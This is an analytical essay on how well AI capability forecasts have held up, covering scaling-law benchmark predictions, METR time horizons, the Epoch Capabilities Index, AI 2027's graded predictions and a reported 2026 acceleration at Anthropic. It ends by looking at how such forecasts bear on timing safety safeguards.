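They fitted the constants c, k and g to small models, then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using 20 times less compute than that model required. They did this for three collections of training text. The table shows the size of each miss relative to the true error rate, so predicting 44% wrong answers when the truth is 40% counts as a miss of 10%.

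| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The averages are far more predictable than single-task scores, but the smallest errors are partly due to luck. If the errors on the 17 tasks were independent and about as large as those on the four single tasks, the average would typically be off by 3% to 9%. The prediction for RedPajama also depended heavily on the largest model in the fit, and its error rose from 0.05% to 10.6% when the researchers left that model out.

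The choice of tasks also made the scores easier to predict. The researchers started with 46 tasks and kept those on which a small model had already beaten chance by at least ten points. Forecasters can't use this filter when they want to predict performance on a task that no model can do yet.

### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose a forecaster's error on each task has two parts. One part is the same for every task, such as the effect of underestimating a new training method. The other part is specific to the task. If the specific parts are independent of each other, then for an average:

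error variance = shared variance + task variance / number of tasks

With a typical shared error of 5 points and a typical task error of 15 points, the total error falls as follows:

| Number of tasks | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 + 225 | 15.8 points |
| 4 | 25 + 56 | 9.0 points |
| 25 | 25 + 9 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 25 + 2.25 | 5.2 points |

Averaging over 25 tasks removes most of the error. Adding another 75 barely reduces it further, and the error can't fall below 5 points however many tasks are averaged.

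Owen's results fit this pattern. If his errors on different tasks had been unrelated, his error for the average of 23 tasks would have been 18 / √23, or about 4 points instead of 6. Solving the formula for his two figures gives a shared error of just under 5 points and a task error of about 17. These estimates are rough because his single-task figure covers more of BIG-Bench than the 23 tasks in the average.

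Averaging also helps less when the tasks are similar. The 17-task average includes two versions of HellaSwag (one with worked examples in the prompt and one without), a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. A model that does unexpectedly well on one version will probably do so on the other too.

A good forecast of an average isn't a good forecast of the individual tasks in it. In the example above, someone who knew the average exactly would still typically miss the score on a single task by about 15 points.

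### How many single tasks are predictable?

The most pessimistic assessment of single tasks, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), uses the same experiment as the accurate 17-task average. It re-examines all 46 tasks and finds that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly in the way the usual formulas assume. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

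The 39% is the share of tasks with well-behaved curves, and it doesn't measure how wrong a forecast would have been. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, although an S-curve can sometimes predict them. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for all the models.

Their comparison with another project is more worrying for forecasters, because three of the ten tasks that appeared in both projects showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps partly because the projects used different numbers of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the project whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

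The text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A poor choice of text could distort predictions for many tasks at once, and averaging wouldn't remove that error.

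Apple researchers disputed the pessimistic view in December 2025. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using loss, by assuming that −log(accuracy) falls as a power of compute. They first rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. Their prediction errors on 12 benchmarks averaged 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

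Those errors are much smaller than Owen's 18 points, but the test was easier because the models shared one training recipe, the predictions didn't reach as far ahead in compute, and the researchers excluded from the fit any model that scored within five points of chance. Their results suggest that many single benchmarks are predictable within one recipe once scores have started to rise, which is compatible with Lourie and colleagues' findings.

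All three critics then helped develop a more accurate method. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of other models' training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks over the rest of the run, with an average error of 2.0 points. S-curves relating accuracy to loss had an average error of 3.6 points, even though they used the true loss at each later stage.

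The network did better partly because it used the model's loss on each of 256,000 pieces of text instead of one average. Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different kinds of text, and a forecaster who sees only the average will miss that difference. Forecasters can therefore lose useful information by averaging the data they forecast from, even though averaging scores over many tasks makes those scores easier to predict.

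The average error of 2.0 points is probably low partly because scores on most of the tasks varied little. Most of the 66 tasks appear to be MMLU subjects, where always guessing the average from earlier runs would have missed by only 3.9 points. On BoolQ, the network was off by 5.3 points. The S-curves had about four times their usual error on models with a different design or training text, and forecasters face the same situation when a new generation of models arrives.

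Poor tuning of small models may also explain some irregular results. *Small-Scale Experiments* found no visible scaling law for loss after trying 4 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate for models as small as 4 million parameters. Lourie and Cho, who also worked on this paper, still cite the 39% figure in it, so they don't seem to think better tuning has solved the problem for tasks.

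### Predicting one test from several others

A forecaster can also use the scores a model already has to predict its score on a new test. Ruan and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. The first, a measure of general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasises reasoning and a third that emphasises programming brought the total to about 97%.
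3. They showed that general capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each model family, although some families get more capability from the same compute than others.
4. For each new task, they fitted an S-curve that converts the three capability measures into a score.

The curve has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with three kinds of capability:

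score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's capabilities, and the other constants depend on the task. A programming task, for example, would give more weight to S₃.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's smaller models, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They found these predictions much more accurate than those based on compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still predicted results well on tasks that researchers had called emergent.

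They also successfully predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks, in which a model has to take a series of actions, using models that scored at least ten points lower. But they tested these predictions on only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on one benchmark, and only on GPT-4 on the other. Both of GPT-4's scores were also averages over many agent tasks, so the result is little evidence that scores on any single task can be predicted.

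In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the method, which uses only general capability. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones. The typical error was 6.8 points when they predicted from the later models' scores on the other benchmarks, 10.2 points when they predicted from compute, and 14.6 points when they predicted from release date.

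The method can't predict when models will reach a given score, because somebody has to build a new model and test it on the other benchmarks before using the curve. It works best for estimating a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones.

Researchers also disagree about what the main capability measure represents. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it mixes up a model's capabilities with its size. A statistical model that separated the two predicted scores on most of 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

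Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. A single component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores, almost exactly the share Ruan and colleagues had found with older models and different tests. But three factors predicted a hidden benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best, so a single measure of general capability misses some information that would help to predict individual benchmarks.

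Zhu also found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, which could limit the value of averaging. In the earlier example, the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of only 0.1. If that correlation were 0.79, a forecaster with a typical error of 15.8 points on one task would still have a typical error of 14.1 points on the average of 25 tasks.

Forecast errors are probably less correlated across benchmarks than the scores themselves. Scores rise together partly because newer models are better at almost everything, and a forecaster who expects this has already accounted for much of the shared improvement. The errors become strongly correlated when the overall trend changes unexpectedly.

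### Predicting later models

On some single benchmarks, the relationship between compute and top scores has been stable over short periods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of open models to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

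The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, where more of the new models scored above the boundary than expected. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shifts to changes in training recipes, which can raise scores without more pretraining compute. Their test is easier than most forecasts, because they checked only levels of compute that both periods covered and didn't have to predict the scores of larger models.

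Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best scores of future models. In their tests on past data, extending the trend in benchmark scores by release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting general capability from release date, and then the benchmark score from general capability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. An average over many tests can therefore improve a forecast of a single test, probably because a new benchmark has too few results to show a reliable trend of its own.

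For their real forecasts, the researchers replaced general capability with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Forecasts based on these ratings had a slightly larger error in the tests, 9.5 points, but ratings were available for almost all the leading models. The researchers published two sets of forecasts for January 2026, one for a simple agent with a few basic tools and one for the best software anyone had built around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public agent.

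| Benchmark | Forecast for simple agent | Forecast for best agent | Best score at the end of 2025 | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | −0.46 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | +0.85 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | |

The last column compares the result with the forecast for the best agent, and a plus sign means progress was faster than forecast. The two misses are slightly smaller than those of the AI Digest's respondents, who had predicted 88% and 62%. The two forecasts averaged 76.5% and the results averaged 81.5%, a miss of 5 points. The single forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points, but in opposite directions, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

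The forecast for RE-Bench failed more clearly. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach a score of 1 in about December 2026, but models reached it at least a year earlier. The actual date was still inside the forecast's 95% range of August 2025 to May 2033. That range reflects the uncertainty, but at almost eight years it is too wide to be much use for planning.

The researchers had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because nearly all their data came from before those models. Adding more benchmarks can't remove this kind of shared error. But it doesn't explain why the SWE-bench Verified result was below the forecast.

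Faulty tests may explain part of that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

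The forecast for when the best agent would reach 90% looks better. Pimpale and colleagues predicted around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was still 80.9% in late February, according to OpenAI, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% by 1 September. The top score must therefore have passed 90% within about six months of the predicted date.

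Vals AI got that 97% with a simple agent. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted that simple agents would not reach 90% until January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late. They had extrapolated from the past performance of simple agents, but newer models probably need much less help from elaborate software.

The 97% may not measure only coding ability. If Vals AI used all 500 problems, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies could recall details of some problems or their solutions from training, which would help them pass tests with unstated requirements. The best agent may therefore have reached 90% on time partly because models had seen the answers.

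Changing how a benchmark is run can also change a model's score, even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded the software and limits it used to run the test. Averaging over many benchmarks would reduce the effect of a change to any one of them. It would help less with memorised answers, because many popular benchmarks are public and their problems could all end up in the same training data.

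## Have forecasts of overall capability held up?

Forecasters have underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow, but the few forecasts of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have been close so far. Both measures combine many tests, so combining tests isn't enough to make a measure predictable. The time horizon has been harder to forecast partly because progress sped up and partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

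### How METR calculates a time horizon

The people METR times on its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs a model several times on each task and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to these results, which is equivalent to:

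chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and METR fits h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR found a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. That makes b about 0.6, so the curve is very flat. The model would then have a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The curves were steeper in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where 80% horizons were about a fifth of 50% horizons.

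Tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Too few long tasks

The suite has 228 tasks, but the short ones reveal little about a model that nearly always passes them. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 tasks needed eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the others. No task takes longer than 30 hours.

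A handful of tasks can therefore change the result for a leading model. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed its excellent results on the five RE-Bench tasks. If horizons double every four months, that drop equals three months of progress.

The human times are also rough estimates. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction would lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

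The choice of curve can make a better model look worse. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

METR's published ranges are wide and don't account for most of these modelling problems. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% range from under three hours to just over 12. At one doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than eight months.

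A time horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have a clear measure of success. Models do worse on messier tasks. They do much better on large software projects whose results are easy to check, because they can keep testing and fixing their work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that 50% horizons on such projects were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected a factor of about four.

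### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

Developers test different models on different benchmarks, so a plain average of each model's scores would reward whoever took the easiest tests. The ECI avoids this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. An invented example, in which both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, shows how this works:

1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
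2. Model A scores 12% on a hard benchmark. The log-odds of 12% are about −2, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult than the easy one.
3. Model B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so it is 20 points more capable than model A. Nobody has tested it on the easy benchmark, but it should score about 88% there.

With hundreds of real scores, such chains of comparison never agree exactly, so Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. It built a mathematics index in much the same way for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and added a penalty for extreme slopes so that a few odd results couldn't distort the scale. Because the scores determine only how models compare with each other, Epoch AI had to choose values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to fix the scale.

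Like the time horizon, the index needs tests that are still hard for the best models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 98% to 99% corresponds to seven points on the index, or about half a year of progress at the recent pace. Two or three faulty questions could produce or prevent such a gain.

The size of a point on the index also depends on the curve assumed in the statistical model. Nothing outside that model establishes that going from 140 to 150 is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Even if index scores start rising twice as fast, AI models may not be becoming useful twice as fast.

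### Forecasts of the time horizon

METR's original paper found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. At the time, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 some 346 days later. Different doubling times would have led to very different forecasts for that date:

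| Forecast method | 50% horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 6.2 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 14.8 hours |
| **Result** | **12.0 hours** |

The seven-month trend gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of 3.5. It was also about six months behind, because GPT-5 had already reached roughly three and a half hours in August 2025. The two shorter doubling times come from METR's January 2026 update and use models from as late as November 2025, so nobody could have known them when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. But a forecaster who relied on the paper's tentative suggestion about 2024 would have done much better than one who used its headline figure.

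Part of the apparent speed-up came from METR changing its tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 with the new one. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but the change would have made a forecast based on the old tasks less accurate even if it was right about AI progress.

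Forecasters who followed the measure closely also revised their expectations. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025. One critic's essay, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, had objected to using the METR trend to justify predictions of very advanced AI before 2030, but in 2026 he added a note saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

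Most forecasters on the LEAP expert panel correctly expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April, but their forecast doesn't show how early they thought this might happen. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. At the faster trend of one doubling every four months, the record would have reached three hours around August, about four months later than it did.

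Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 was almost certainly too low. If the record had grown at a steady rate from 4 hours 49 minutes in January to 24 hours in December, it would have reached 12 hours in late July. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, which left ten months for the one further doubling needed to reach her forecast.

METR can't confirm when that doubling happened, because it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. The same limit makes a more specific forecast hard to check. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared 19 earlier models' horizons with their combined benchmark scores and predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR had not yet tested. METR added an early version of the model to its results in May and published its warning about readings above 16 hours on the same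 day. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Forecasts of the Epoch index

Cotra's January forecast that the ECI would reach 169 by the end of 2026 has done much better. It almost exactly matched the past trend of 15.5 points a year, which would have put the record at 164 to 166 in September. The actual record that month was 166.

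The same person made both forecasts at the same time, so differences in skill can't explain why one was so much more accurate. The units exaggerate the contrast. If the index rises by 15.5 points a year and time horizons double every four months, one doubling corresponds to about five points. A forecast five points too low on the index is then equivalent to one that is too low by half on the time horizon, though it looks much closer. But her horizon forecast was still less accurate when measured in time. It was five or six months off in February, while the index was within a few weeks of its trend in September.

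### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, forecast many quantities leading up to AI automating its own development during 2027. In early 2026, the project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. A score of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast.

| Area | What AI 2027 predicted | What happened |
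|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| 80% time horizon | Two different published curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | Behind schedule |
| Compute | Continued fast growth | Mostly on schedule |

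The project's main finding was that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's valuation illustrates how such a figure can be calculated. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. A rise to $500 billion took two months in the scenario and about six in reality, or about a third of the predicted pace.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest. The best score rose from 72%, the scenario's starting point, to 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the scenario's forecast of 85%. The 72% was probably OpenAI's announced score for o3, the same inflated starting point that some respondents to the AI Digest's survey had used.

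The time horizon has two grades because the project had published two curves. One came from the model behind the scenario, using a typical simulation in which AI surpasses human programmers in March 2027. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as on that curve. The other appeared on a chart the project had shared, and an error made it rise too steeply. Horizons grew only 0.66 times as fast as on that one. The 1.04 figure is the better test of the project's reasoning, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for what it told the public, because most readers had seen the chart.

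The shortfall in research speed-up is partly due to the project lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. As a result, its new estimate for the end of that year was close to its old estimate for the beginning.

The largest training run was the possible exception on compute. The project guessed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but was extremely unsure.

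The headline figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The project averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method used. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of those 15 were predictions about compute, which had done well.

The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. In a simplified example, if all seven compute predictions were exactly on schedule, the other eight must have averaged 53% to produce a mean of 75%. If compute were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four each scored 53%, the average would be 62%. The same events give a lower average because compute counts for 20% of the result instead of 47%.

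The project preferred the lower figure because its main uncertainty is how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute, and it can track capability directly. That is reasonable for predicting when AI will automate research, but someone judging the team's forecasting in general has less reason to discount nearly half of its predictions.

The choice moves the implied dates by about a year. In the scenario, AI surpasses human programmers 23 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted pace, that would take 40 months, until the summer of 2028. At 84%, it would take 27 months, until the summer of 2027.

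Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, such as coding agents that are useful but unreliable. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the actual lead at two months or less. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and vague predictions leave them a lot of room for judgment. A reader pointed out that the project hadn't named the company it thought was in the lead.

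### The change of pace in 2024

Many of these forecasts depended on whether people noticed that progress had sped up in 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on the ECI, METR's time horizons, its own mathematics index and an index of WeirdML results. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated.

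On every measure except WeirdML, the most accurate method fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was too little data from before reasoning models. The measures on which progress did speed up mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

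This is good evidence of a speed-up, but it would not have given forecasters much warning, because in the summer of 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line to models that didn't exist yet. Several curves that keep accelerating also fitted the data almost as well as the two straight lines, and these fits would give enormously different forecasts for 2028.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

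In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

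| Estimate | Speed since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR found that Anthropic's progress in the latest year was 1.9 times as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from October 2025 would have underestimated progress a year later by about 11 months at the old pace, or nearly six months at the new one.

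METR offered two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 with other developers' models included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make a comparison across all developers misleading.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. It was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI). A forecaster who saw only public models would therefore have detected a smaller change.

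METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing or assisting research. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public has one index with a wide range, and has to trust METR that the rest of the evidence supports a similar conclusion.

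### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI causes 80% of the increase. If both are right, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027.

Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR's central estimate is right, that was a serious miss. But if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which METR wouldn't find surprising, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, so his forecast could be correct or badly wrong, depending on how much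 faster overall progress is.

All the update's authors now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Some of these extrapolations rely on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. The update offers several possible reasons why the project's earlier model failed but reaches no firm conclusion.

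In August, the project found that events were moving more slowly than in AI 2027, and in November it found that they were ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the August figure covers many quantities, while the November one covers only the speed-up from AI. But at the beginning of 2026, that speed-up was one of the areas lagging behind the scenario. Neither the average grade nor the earlier grade for the speed-up was much help in predicting what METR would report.

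Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from more compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
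3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. She put the current figure at perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, surprisingly close to ten times, but such reports are weak support. A METR study published in February 2026 had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times for coding, although METR thought people who expected AI to help had been less willing to take part. Anyone who finds ten times implausible has reason to doubt either METR's estimate or Cotra's assumption that work and compute matter equally.

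### The sceptics' replies

One objection is that Anthropic did speed up, but perhaps only because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the highest score across all companies isn't rising four times as fast as it used to.

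The ECI partly supports this, since the overall record was still close to its earlier trend in September 2026. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 also partly fits this explanation. The disagreement is about why Anthropic's progress has stayed faster, and METR's evidence on that is mostly secret. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new speed, but if AI is now driving that progress, it should probably get faster still, and other companies should speed up again too.

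Another LessWrong user, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. This changes a one-year forecast by only about four points. METR's trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15, and 1.63 times that is about 25.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that benchmarks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their employees gave to AI. The time horizons at 80% success were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models, converted from ECI scores to METR's scale, were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or the METR trend implied.

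Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's. Part of the disagreement could come from tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam's critics raised. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon. The impossible tasks would then make its measured 80% horizon five times shorter, but its measured 50% horizon only about a third shorter. With a curve as flat as Opus 4.6's, the measured 80% horizon would be about ten times shorter.

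Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap without AI being any less capable on the other tasks. They wouldn't explain slow growth as easily, unless they had become more common between June and October.

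## Which forecasts can safety plans rest on?

Whether AI progress has sped up again matters most to people who must finish a safeguard before a dangerous capability arrives. Each kind of forecast gives them only part of what they need to know: which capability to prepare for, roughly when it will arrive, and whether that leaves enough time to build the safeguard.

| Forecast | What a planner can use it for | What it leaves out |
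|---|---|---|
| Compute and spending | Budgets, and how many developers regulators will have to watch | What the models can do |
| Training loss | Knowing before a training run that a stronger model is coming | Which abilities it will have, and gains from later training |
| Composite indexes and time horizons | Start dates for safeguards that take a long time | Which danger comes first |
| One dangerous capability | Choosing the right safeguard | A reliable date |

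These gaps matter more for some safeguards than for others. Stronger data centre security protects against many dangers, so its planners mostly need to know when it must be ready. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps only against biological weapons, so its planners also need to know whether to expect that danger.

### How much warning a trend gives

Suppose a safeguard takes 15 months to build, and people will need it when AI models reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. The best model today has a horizon of two hours, so the threshold is three doublings away. METR's original trend had horizons doubling every seven months, but by early 2026 some people who follow the measure closely expected them to double about every four.

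| Doubling time | Threshold arrives in | Latest start for the safeguard | Horizon at that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 6 months from now | 3.6 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 months ago | 1.2 hours |

If horizons double every four months, the safeguard will be three months late even if work starts today. The builders would have to cover the gap some other way, for example by delaying the model. To avoid the gap, they would have needed an earlier trigger:

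level at which to start = threshold / 2^(build time / doubling time)

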